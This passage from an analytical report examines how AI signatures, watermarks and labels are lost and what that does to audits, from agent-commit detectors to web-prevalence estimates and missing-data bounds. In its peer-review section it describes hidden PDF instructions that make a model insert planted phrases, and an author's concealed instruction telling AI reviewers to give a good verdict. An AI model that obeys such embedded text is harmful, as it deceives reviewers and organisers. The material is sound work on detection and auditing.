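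Detectors rely mainly on how agents describe their work. In a typical project, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. Without the message, the word-based detector's AUC falls to 0.716. When Claude Code's commits were compared with human commits of similar size from the same project and month, the full detector's AUC was only 0.600. Using the code alone, it was 0.533, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

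A developer who deletes Claude's co-author line may well also replace the long message above it, which removes most of the remaining evidence. This is a serious problem for recovering lost signatures. The experiment deleted signatures but left the rest of the messages mostly unchanged. Horikawa and colleagues also caution that detecting such commits is not the same as detecting undisclosed AI use.

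The detectors also performed poorly on agents missing from their training data. The word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.524 when it was trained only on other agents. A second detector, based mostly on features such as message length and change size, had a higher AUC of 0.702. But at the threshold chosen for the known agents, it identified only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, so an auditor who used it to count a new agent's commits would miss almost all of them.

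Even for known agents, a detector can produce misleading trends. The researchers trained one on commits from June 2025 and kept it unchanged for the next 14 months. Its precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32.0% as Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, which made a flagged commit more likely to be Claude's by chance. The detector never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month.

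A stronger general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, performed about the same as the word-based detector. Given 16 labelled examples, it had an AUC of 0.802 on a smaller sample, compared with the detector's 0.799.

Some published scores measure performance on an easier task. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, reports an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 97.2% for a classifier that only had to decide which of five known agents had made a pull request. The classifier was never given pull requests from people, so the score does not show how well it would tell agents' work from theirs.

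These detectors may be somewhat more precise than measured, because some of the commits labelled human could be unsigned agent work. Ghaleb found signs of this in AIDev, where a classifier given no AI markers rated 87 pull requests labelled human as very likely to come from an agent. Of those, 39.1% disclosed AI help, compared with 5.0% of all pull requests labelled human. Detectors can therefore help an auditor choose which commits to inspect first, but they cannot establish who wrote a particular commit or reliably count agents' work.

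### How long agent and human code lasts

Lost signatures also affect studies that compare agents' code with people's. One common question is whether agents write "disposable" code that developers soon have to replace. In this research, *survival* means that code remains unmodified, not that a signal survives.

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues examined how much the answer depends on the method. Their main data were 644,177 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. Of these requests, 1,327 came from humans, 412 from Devin and 1,055 from the four other AIDev agents, which the researchers call human-supervised. They followed each line until someone modified it or 2025 ended.

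They report *hazard ratios*, which compare how likely agents' and people's lines are to be modified at any given moment. If 10 in 1,000 unmodified human lines change in a day and the hazard ratio is 0.8, then 8 in 1,000 unmodified agent lines do. A ratio below 1 means agents' code lasts longer than people's.

| How the researchers compared the code | Human-supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
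| Each line counts once | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request counts once | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Each line counts once, with third-party and generated files included | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Each line counts once, compared only within the same project | 0.81 | 1.06 |

Devin's code seems to last longer than human code in some rows and not as long in others. A single pull request to the pdfme project explains much of the difference. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and people modified only 4.8% of them. Without it, the ratio in the first row rises from 0.90 to 1.42. Counting each pull request once gives this one the same weight as any other, regardless of size.

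The very low ratios in the fourth row come mostly from one bundled file in the human group. A tool creates such files by packing code together, and projects regenerate them in bulk, which makes thousands of human lines look modified at once. These automatic changes have little to do with how well people write code.

The line-tracking method also matters, because a tracker that checks the same line number in later versions of a file can mistake a moved line for a modified one. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the modifications it flagged were real, compared with 98.7% for the tracker used in the main analysis.

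The results are also much less certain than the number of lines suggests, because one commit can modify thousands of lines, and those lines are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 for Devin in the first row, which seems to show that its code lasts longer. Allowing for lines from the same project changing together widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, which is compatible with Devin's code lasting for a much longer or much shorter time.

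The researchers then ran 88 analyses with different combinations of these choices, 44 for each group of agents. After allowing for dependence within projects, code from the human-supervised agents lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 analyses and significantly less time in one. The other 19 showed no clear difference. For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses showed no clear difference. The evidence that supervised agents' code lasts at least as long as people's is therefore fairly consistent, though it comes mostly from Copilot. The data cannot settle the question for Devin because only 31 projects had both Devin's code and human code, so a comparison within projects could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more.

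Developers change code to add features as well as to fix bugs, so a modified line is not necessarily faulty. Xia and Miller had earlier found that agents' code received more bug fixes than human code, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the ratio was 0.68 when they identified bug fixes mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

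Signatures can distort such classifications directly. In the team's earlier work, a rule that searched for "auth" to find security-related commits also matched the "Co-authored-by" lines that agents add. This raised the apparent share of preventive changes to 29.7% for agents' code, compared with 18.8% for human code, and doubled the overall difference between the two groups. With whole-word matching, the groups looked almost the same.

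### Hidden agent code in the human group

Any of these comparisons could be wrong if the human group contains unsigned agent code. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev and found evidence in 11 of them (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%) that an AI tool had written the code or the description.

This figure could be too low, as could Ghaleb's very similar 5.0% from the same dataset, because neither check can detect AI work that left no trace in the request.

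The researchers tested whether hidden agent code could change their result. They assumed that it made up 2.8%, 5.5% or 8.9% of the lines counted as human, and that people either never modified it, modified it as often as the supervised agents' code, or modified it as often as human code. The approximate hazard ratios stayed below 1 in all nine scenarios, ranging from 0.78 to 0.87 for the supervised agents and from 0.84 to 0.93 for Devin.

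However, the calculation mixes hidden code into the observed human rate, in the same way as the contamination formula for a human baseline. If the human group already contains hidden agent code, the observed rate of 25.0% is the mixture, and the analyst needs to take the hidden code out. If a share c of the lines is hidden agent code and people modified a share m of it, the rate for purely human code is

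(0.25 − c × m) / (1 − c)

With the same nine scenarios, this gives ratios of about 0.70 to 0.78 for the supervised agents and 0.75 to 0.84 for Devin. The conclusion about direction holds, but removing the hidden code widens the gap between agents and people, whereas the published calculation narrows it.

None of the nine scenarios covers the case where people modify hidden code more often than human code, which could happen if developers tend to remove signatures from code they expect to rework. At a hidden share of 5.5%, the supervised agents' ratio would stay below 1, at about 0.97, even if people had modified every hidden line. Devin's ratio would rise above 1 if people had modified more than about 85% of those lines.

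The share of hidden lines could also be very different from the share of hidden pull requests. Automation bots opened an estimated 21% of the requests in the human group, but requests from bot accounts contributed only 676 of its 378,756 lines. Hidden agent work could instead be concentrated in a few large requests. The largest human request added more than 34,000 lines, so if an agent wrote it, about 9% of the human lines would be hidden agent code. The five largest requests contain a quarter of all the human lines, so checking who wrote them would reduce this uncertainty more than checking hundreds of small ones.

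## Misuse and prevalence statistics: peer review, web text and images

A planted phrase survives almost exclusively on unmodified outputs, because anyone who edits the text can delete it. In 2026, the organisers of a large academic conference used such phrases to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written, or how often platforms label AI images, rely on other evidence, but editing and file handling distort them too.

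### Planted phrases at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026, according to Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned any use of language models, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding a paper or polishing a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

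*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked compliance. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the submitted review would usually contain the phrases. A person then checked every match.

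The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. They removed the reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of the 506 were "reciprocal reviewers", whom a submission's authors had designated to review in return.

The organisers put the family-wise error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the Policy A reviews, at 0.0001. It can be so low because the two phrases for each paper are drawn at random from 170,000. If a human-written review happens to contain 10 of the 170,000, the chance that these include both of that paper's phrases is (10/170,000) × (9/169,999), or about 1 in 320 million. Across 40,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 8,000.

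ICML's method built on one that Rao, Kumar and colleagues had already tested in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*. They ran it on 38,050 human-written reviews from another conference and got no false positives. The 795 detections are therefore strong evidence that violations occurred, and they probably include very few false accusations.

### From 795 detections to the number of violations

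ICML could count a violation only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, the model followed the hidden instruction to include certain phrases, and the reviewer left those phrases in the review. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Nobody measured how often reviewers left the phrases in.

Suppose 80% of models complied and half of the violators left the phrases in. ICML would then have caught 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the violations that began with an uploaded PDF, and 795 detections would imply 795/0.4, or about 1,990 violations. The assumed half has a large effect on the answer:

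| Violators who leave the phrases in | Share of violations caught | Implied violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 990 |
| 75% | 60% | 1,330 |
| 50% | 40% | 1,990 |
| 25% | 20% | 3,980 |
| 10% | 8% | 9,940 |

Uncertainty about the models matters less. If 95% of them complied instead of 80%, the middle row would fall from 1,990 to about 1,670.

The share of reviewers who leave the phrases in could plausibly be high or low. Rao and colleagues found that their method still worked when a second model paraphrased the review, so a reviewer who disguises the text automatically may still be caught. But a reviewer who reads the text may delete an odd phrase because it does not fit, and if a match requires both phrases, deleting one avoids detection.

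The same reviewer may also have behaved differently from one paper to the next. Reviewers wrote about five reviews each on average, and anyone who pasted unedited AI text every time would have had about 80% of their reviews flagged. Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had more than half flagged. Most of the others probably used AI for only some of their reviews, or edited some of them enough to remove the phrases.

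The totals in the table exclude reviewers who used AI without uploading the PDF. For example, a reviewer who asked a chatbot to polish their own rough notes broke Policy A, but the chatbot never received the hidden instruction. The method cannot detect such violations, so no assumption about the other two steps can recover their number.

### The 1% figure and the anonymous survey

The figure of about 1% also has the wrong denominator for a violation rate, because it includes reviews under Policy B, which the organisers did not penalise. If half of the reviews fell under Policy A, the detected share of Policy A reviews would be about 2%.

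Dudík reports that in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the Policy A reviewers who responded said they had used a language model anyway. By comparison, if half of the 17,000 reviewers worked under Policy A, the 506 caught through the planted phrases would be about 6% of them.

The true rate may differ from 22.5%. Only 1,486 people across both policies answered the survey, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Some rule-breakers may have lied even though the survey was anonymous. The survey also covered uses that could never have left the phrases in a review. But the gap is consistent with the organisers' warning that the phrases may catch only the most careless uses, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes the answer.

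For the same reason, the 795 reviews would be a poor sample for judging how often AI introduces false criticisms of a paper. The sample would miss reviews in which careful reviewers corrected the AI's errors, which would make AI assistance look worse than it is. It could also miss reviews in which careless reviewers hid their use of AI, which could make it look better.

ICML also assigned some reviewers and papers to a policy at random. Dudík found that the policy had almost no effect on paper scores or final decisions, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This is reassuring about the choice of policy, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many Policy A reviewers used AI anyway and the two groups differed less in their actual AI use than the rules intended.

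### The dispute over hidden prompts

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts later in 2026 and drew more public criticism. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots but lets them use chatbots for background research. The hidden prompt reaches the model only if someone uploads the paper, so it suits NeurIPS's rule better than it suited ICML's.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the objections. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship between reviewers and organisers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said hidden prompts would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, called the method feasible and said researchers had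 shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text.

ICML's error rate of 0.0001 covers false matches against reviewers, but not cases where a reviewer mistakes the organisers' prompt for the authors' own. Auer made this mistake after converting a PDF to a Word document, which made the prompt visible. Auer initially rejected the paper, and withdrew the rejection only after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading about others on Reddit. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers.

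Auer's suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide prompts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint whose graph contained a tiny instruction in a matching colour, telling an AI reviewer to reach a good verdict. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The journal version lacked the text box, so the same search would have found nothing in it. However, a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* was published with a hidden prompt, and the publisher has since retracted it.

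Organisers could make their prompts harder to recognise. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) describes instructions that look like nonsense to a person but make a model insert the chosen phrase. That might prevent some evasion, but it would do little to satisfy critics who object to the secrecy.

The NeurIPS phrases may also need a different check for false positives. The Transmitter's examples include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. If a conference uses common phrases instead of drawing phrases at random from a long list, it needs to know how often those common phrases appear in human reviews.

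Comparisons between years are unreliable once the detection method is public. ICML's method was public for almost the entire review period, and reviewers who know about the phrases can delete them. If a future conference finds 300 violations instead of 795, the drop could mean that fewer reviewers broke the rules or that more of them deleted the phrases.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

Ordinary web pages contain no planted phrases, and outsiders can rarely test for a provider's watermark. Researchers therefore mostly use software that checks whether a text's style resembles AI writing. Rewriting an AI draft can weaken that resemblance, just as it can weaken a watermark.

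Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026) that 23.6% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive, going back to January 2019. Their estimate excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as short posts, and anything behind a login, such as much of social media.

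The researchers ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. Open Pangram was trained on labelled examples, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They then corrected for false alarms and missed AI text. They estimated the false alarms from snapshots taken before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, and the misses from collections of texts of known origin.

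In the early snapshots, taken before ChatGPT existed, Open Pangram falsely flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Bilingual pages make up about a quarter of the total, so their false alarms alone would have added roughly 7 percentage points to the raw flag rate.

### Edited text in the detector benchmarks

The estimate is weaker on edited text. In the headline figure, "AI-edited" means that a model revised a text, possibly one that a person wrote, whereas an edited output is an AI text that someone revised. The closest collection to the second case is AITDNA, which has 258 English texts that people wrote together with a language model. The models produced a median of 77% of the words or word fragments in these texts.

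Open Pangram flagged 94% of the co-written texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. Visokay and colleagues used AITDNA only to compare the detectors and left it out of the correction. Another collection, EditLens, contains AI-edited text, but Open Pangram had trained on part of it, so the researchers excluded the overlapping data from that detector's correction. The correction for the main detector therefore uses mostly text written entirely by AI.

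This could push an estimate in either direction. Suppose 30% of pages contain AI text, half of them entirely AI-written and half co-written, and the detector raises no false alarms. If it catches 72% of the entirely AI-written pages and 94% of the co-written ones, it would flag 24.9% of all pages. An analyst who assumes it catches 72% of both would estimate that 34.6% of pages contain AI text, which is too high. If the detector caught only 34% of the co-written pages, the same analyst would estimate 22.1%, which is too low.

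These figures do not show how biased the 23.6% estimate is, because the researchers' model is more complicated and nobody knows how many web pages are co-written. The benchmarks also cover different models and kinds of writing, so editing may explain little of the gap between 72% and 94%.

The evidence is even weaker for languages other than English. The researchers had no labelled AI-edited text in these languages, and Open Pangram detected only 36% of the entirely AI-written text in them. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the validation data did not cover. The estimate for pages without English was 17.0%, but it ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under alternative versions of the model that still allowed the detectors' accuracy to change over time.

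The second detector, Binoculars, also provides little check on the estimate. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, far below its detection rates on the benchmarks. The overall estimate therefore depends mainly on one detector.

The published 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrow because it assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed only once after the early snapshots. Without that change, the estimate rises to 27.7%, although that version fits the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, the researchers let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, and the latest estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The pilot data could not distinguish gradual drift from a single change. The share of AI text has clearly risen since 2022, but its current level is less certain than the interval suggests.

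### Studies that report raw flag rates

Other studies report the share of pages that a detector flags, without correcting for the detector's errors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also used Open Pangram and flagged 10% of English pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

Much of this gap comes from which pages the researchers counted. Bestvater and colleagues included pages with little text, such as menus. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they had included such pages, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The teams also used different detector thresholds. Pew Research Center published the 10% figure, and at the threshold given in its methodology, Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from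 before ChatGPT. This stricter threshold reduces false alarms but probably misses more AI text, including AI drafts that people have rewritten.

Bestvater and colleagues also report a figure of 35% for pages published after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. A business blog, for example, may be more likely to show a date than a dentist's home page.

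In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated that 35% of websites newly published around mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. They took the oldest archived copy of each page and ran a detector on its longest paragraph. Using the oldest copy excludes later edits, but not edits made before publication. And because the detector checked only the longest paragraph, a page with one long human-written paragraph and ten short AI-written ones would count as human-written.

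The two 35% figures support each other less than they appear to, because one covers dated pages from nearly four years, the other covers new websites from a few months, and neither corrects for detector errors. The share for the whole web could also be lower, since the web still contains many pages from before ChatGPT.

### Cropped images

Meta puts an invisible watermark called Content Seal in every picture from its image generator, Muse Image. In July 2026, Reuters tested whether Meta's detector could still find the watermark after cropping. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports that the detector recognised all 40 original images. When Reuters cropped them to roughly a third or a half of their size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%).

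Meta replied that the detector was still a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. The test used only 40 images, so the 95% interval for the share missed is wide, from about 40% to 69%, and lighter crops might affect detection less. Still, people can crop a picture without intending to conceal anything, and the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, describes cropping as one of the most common changes people make to images.

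A detection rate measured on original files can therefore mislead an auditor. Suppose people post 1,000 Muse images and crop 400 of them as heavily as Reuters did. One percent of the uncropped images are deceptive, compared with 5% of the cropped ones, perhaps because people crop out details that would give a fake away. In total, 26 images, or 2.6%, are deceptive. The detector would find all 600 uncropped images and 180 of the cropped ones. Of these 780 images, 15 are deceptive, so the auditor would report that 1.9% of Muse images are deceptive.

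### Platform labels

An AI image can also lose its label when nobody edits it. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

In a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a post received a label depended on the platform, the tool that made it and the device used to upload it.

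LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67% but missed content from different companies. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Google, OpenAI and Meta store the information in different formats, and each platform reads only some of them.

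A count of LinkedIn's labels will therefore include none of Meta's images, and a count of Pinterest's labels will include none of Google's, however many are posted (a structural zero). If someone posted equal numbers of images from all three companies on both platforms, a researcher comparing the labels would conclude that LinkedIn users never use Meta's generator and Pinterest users never use Google's.

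A researcher also can't correct LinkedIn's total by dividing it by 0.67, because that rate reflects the mix of tools in Indicator's test. If 90% of the AI images on LinkedIn came from Meta, the platform would label about 10% of them, and dividing by 0.67 would still leave most of them out. The researcher needs a separate rate for each tool, and an outside count of images from any tool whose rate is zero.

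A missing label does not prove that the signal is gone. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on the C2PA metadata standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. A platform could therefore count AI images that an outside researcher cannot identify from its public pages.

Checking the images directly may not help the researcher much. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that offer generative AI tools, and found none for seven of them. Only one of the six detectors they found recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

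### Account logs and misuse reports

An AI company can also count misuse from its own account logs. A log that stores each request and the system's answer is a generation log, so editing the answer later cannot remove the case from it.

However, an AI company's logs may not show whether a request broke a rule. If the company searched them for uploaded ICML papers, it could find reviews whose authors later deleted both planted phrases, but it would not know which users had agreed to Policy A's ban. Some uploads might come from authors who wanted feedback on their own papers. ICML knew which reviewers had agreed to the ban but not who had uploaded a paper, so neither organisation could count all the violations alone.

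Before comparing misuse reports, a reader needs to know what each company counts. If one group of fraudsters runs 60 accounts and 40 other people run one each, a company could report 100 banned accounts or 41 cases. Both figures would be correct, but neither would show how many harmful outputs there were or how many of them anyone used.

Logs also create selection bias, because a company can report only the misuse it learns about through its filters, its staff or outside complaints. A better filter can therefore raise the number of bans even if fraud has not increased. People who run an open model on their own computers leave no account log with its developer, so a count based on those logs cannot include them.

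## What can be concluded from surviving records alone

If edited outputs always lose their signal, any figure for all outputs depends partly on an assumption about the edited ones. In the pharmacy chain's repair scenario, the auditor found wrong doses in 120 of the 4,000 unmodified leaflets (3%) but could not identify the 6,000 edited ones. The auditor therefore could not calculate the true overall rate, which was 1.8%, from the surviving records alone.

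### When reweighting works

Inverse-probability weighting goes back to Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). They estimate a population total by summing y/π over the sampled units, where y is the quantity of interest and π is the unit's chance of being sampled (textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*).

Suppose a quarter of the edited leaflets keep their watermark, and this rate is the same whether or not the dose is wrong. The auditor then has 4,000 unmodified leaflets with 120 wrong doses and 1,500 edited ones with 15. Counting each edited leaflet four times gives 120 + 4 × 15 = 180 wrong doses in 10,000 leaflets, which is the correct total.

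To do this, the auditor has to identify which surviving leaflets were edited, for example by comparing them with logged drafts, and know how often edited leaflets keep their watermark. Edited leaflets with a wrong dose must also be as likely to keep their watermark as other edited leaflets. If they kept it 40% of the time, the auditor would find 24 of them instead of 15 and estimate 216 wrong doses.

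Very low survival probabilities make the estimate unstable. If only 1% of edited leaflets kept their watermark, each survivor would count as 100. The 60 edited leaflets with a wrong dose would all disappear from the dataset about 55% of the time, and the auditor would then report a rate of 1.2%. If one survived, the auditor would report 2.2%. The average over many audits would be the correct 1.8%, but no single audit could produce that figure. For this reason, the theory behind the method usually requires survival probabilities to stay above some fixed positive number, a condition that *Models for the Propensity Score that Contemplate the Positivity Assumption* (2017) calls strict positivity.

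When edited leaflets never survive, reweighting can fail without warning. Suppose the generation log records length, date and branch but not editing, and 40% of the leaflets in every category survive. The auditor gives each surviving leaflet a weight of 2.5 and estimates 300 wrong doses in 10,000, the same 3% as before reweighting. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) recommends looking for estimated probabilities near zero as a warning sign. Here every estimate is 40%, because each category mixes leaflets that always survive with leaflets that never do.

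The auditor could instead build a model that predicts errors from a leaflet's length and subject, then apply it to the edited leaflets. But the model would learn only from unmodified leaflets, so it could not account for the doses that pharmacists corrected. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that such gaps can make the usual target quantities impossible to determine, and they give guidance on choosing a different target. An obvious choice for the auditor is the error rate of unmodified leaflets.

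### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who still wants a figure for all leaflets can work out the lowest and highest rates that fit the data. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed how to do this without assuming anything about why data are missing. The overall rate has two parts:

P(harm) = P(unmodified) × P(harm | unmodified) + P(edited) × P(harm | edited)

The auditor lacks only P(harm | edited), the share of edited leaflets with a wrong dose, which must lie between 0 and 1. If no edited leaflet has a wrong dose, the overall rate is 0.4 × 3%, or 1.2%. If every edited leaflet has one, the rate is 1.2% + 60%, or 61.2%.

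Manski's own example was a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985. Six months later they found 64 of them, of whom 21 (33%) had a home. The rate for all 106 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 42 missing men had a home, to 59%, if all of them did.

The width of the range equals the share of missing cases, whatever the harm rate among the others, so collecting more unmodified leaflets doesn't narrow it. Sampling error widens the range slightly, to about 1.0% to 61.4%, because the 3% could plausibly be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) makes this kind of adjustment when it bounds reviewers' average expertise and confidence under assignment rules that a conference had not used.

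For rare harms, the lower end of the range is usually more useful than the upper end. The upper end here, 61% of leaflets with a wrong dose, is implausible. But if the chain had promised to keep errors below 1%, the auditor could conclude from the lower end that it had broken the promise, setting aside sampling error, without knowing anything about the edited leaflets.

Comparisons are harder because the widths of the two ranges add up. If 40% of each drafting tool's leaflets are unmodified and those have a 3% error rate, the difference between the tools' true rates could be anything from −60 to +60 percentage points. Even modest losses of records can leave it unclear which rate is higher. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a treatment raises the risk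 of an outcome by about 17 percentage points and about 21% of the outcomes are missing. The worst-case range for the effect runs from −7 to +35 points.

### Without the total

All of this requires the total number of outputs. If the auditor has the 4,000 marked leaflets but no log, the chain could have used 4,000 leaflets or 100,000. With 100,000, the rate could be anywhere from 0.12% to 96.12%. As the possible total grows, the range approaches 0% to 100%, which leaves no useful upper or lower bound on the rate. The auditor can conclude only that there were at least 120 incidents.

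In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1977) calls a sample *censored* if the analyst can estimate from it how likely a case is to be observed, and *truncated* if not. A watermark search gives a censored sample if there is a generation log and a truncated one otherwise. Heckman adds that the difference disappears if the analyst knows the probability of observation from another source. A reliable outside estimate that staff edit 60% of leaflets would therefore restore the range of 1.2% to 61.2%, even without a log.

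### Assumptions that narrow the range

Most auditors would be willing to assume something about the edited leaflets. The table shows what several assumptions imply for the overall rate.

| Assumption about the edited leaflets | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% to 61.2% |
| Their error rate is between a third and three times that of unmodified leaflets | 1.8% to 6.6% |
| Their error rate is between half and twice that of unmodified leaflets | 2.1% to 4.8% |
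| Their error rate is no higher than that of unmodified leaflets | 1.2% to 3% |
| As in the previous row, and at least a fifth of the edits were routine | about 1.6% to 3% |
| Their error rate is the same as that of unmodified leaflets | 3% |

The true rate of 1.8% is only just inside the range in the second row. The half-to-twice assumption gives a range that looks more precise but excludes the true rate, because pharmacists cut the error rate of edited leaflets to a third of the rate for unmodified ones.

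The assumption that edited leaflets are no worse than unedited ones makes sense if people edit to fix problems. If they edit to hide problems, it may be more sensible to assume that edited leaflets are no better, and the range becomes 3% to 61.2%.

The row about routine edits uses an idea from Rubinstein and colleagues. They treat missing outcomes as an unknown mixture of cases missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome and cases missing for reasons related to it. In a drug trial, for example, some patients drop out because they move house and others because of side effects. The analyst only has to set a limit on the share of each kind, without knowing which patient is which. If at least a fifth of the edits only adapted leaflets to a house style, and those leaflets have the same 3% error rate as unmodified ones, the uncertain group shrinks from 6,000 leaflets to at most 4,800.

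### Pattern-mixture models and the tipping point

A *pattern-mixture model* describes observed and missing cases separately, then combines them in proportion to their numbers. Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, contrasts this with a *selection model*, which describes the whole population, then how each case's chance of being observed depends on its characteristics.

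The simplest pattern-mixture model for the leaflets has one unknown number, c, the error rate of edited leaflets divided by that of unmodified ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* uses the same device for patients who drop out of a trial. Setting c to 0.9, for example, assumes that their quality of life is 10% lower than that of similar patients who stayed. The analyst chooses c, because the data cannot provide it. For the leaflets,

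overall rate = 3% × (0.4 + 0.6c)

If c is 1, the overall rate is 3%, and if c is 1/3, it is 1.8%. The auditor can run a sensitivity analysis with a range of values for c, or work backwards from a decision. Suppose the chain would stop using the tool if more than 5% of its leaflets had a wrong dose. The *tipping point*, the value of c at which the overall rate reaches 5%, is about 2.1, which corresponds to an error rate of 6.3% among edited leaflets.

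*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* recommends this approach for patient registries because an analyst can calculate how wrong the missing-at-random assumption would have to be to change a conclusion, even though nobody can determine from the registry why patients failed to respond.

The tipping point depends on how much is missing. If 80% of the leaflets were unmodified instead of 40%, c would have to reach 4.3. The tipping point is also affected by sampling error in the 3% figure. As that figure rises across its plausible range, from 2.5% to 3.5%, the tipping point falls from about 2.7 to 1.7.

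Someone still has to judge whether 2.1 is plausible. In the repair scenario c was 1/3, and in the concealment scenario it was 3. One way to choose a range is to ask experts, as *How much can we learn about missing data?* did for a psychiatric trial. Almost all of them thought the missing patients' average score would be within 10 points of the observed average. For the leaflets, pharmacists would be the natural people to ask, although those who conceal AI use have a reason to give a reassuring answer.

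The tipping point can be easier to judge when restated as survival probabilities. If 5% of all leaflets were wrong, 120 of the 500 wrong leaflets (24%) and 3,880 of the 9,500 correct ones (41%) would have survived. The auditor can then ask whether a wrong leaflet could be that much less likely to keep its watermark.

*A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* recommends trying both kinds of model when there is no strong reason to prefer one, and warns that comparisons between two groups are most sensitive when the missing cases differ from the observed ones in opposite directions. Suppose two tools each have a 3% rate among unmodified leaflets, which make up 40% of each tool's total. Let c be the rate among modified leaflets divided by the rate among unmodified ones. If c is the same for both tools, their true rates are equal. But if one tool's users repair its drafts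 (c = 1/3) and the other's conceal their use (c = 3), the true rates are 1.8% and 6.6%.

### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's method is meant to estimate the selection effect from the data instead of assuming its size. He applied it to married women's wages and working hours, which researchers observe only for women who have jobs. Of the 1,735 women in his sample, 812 had worked in the year he studied. If the others would have earned more or less than similar women with jobs, an ordinary analysis of the 812 would be misleading.

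The model has an outcome equation and a selection equation. Suppose a company wants the average security score, from 0 to 100, of all its AI-written commits, but can score only those that still have a signature. For each commit,

security score = Xβ + U₁

survival index = Zγ + U₂

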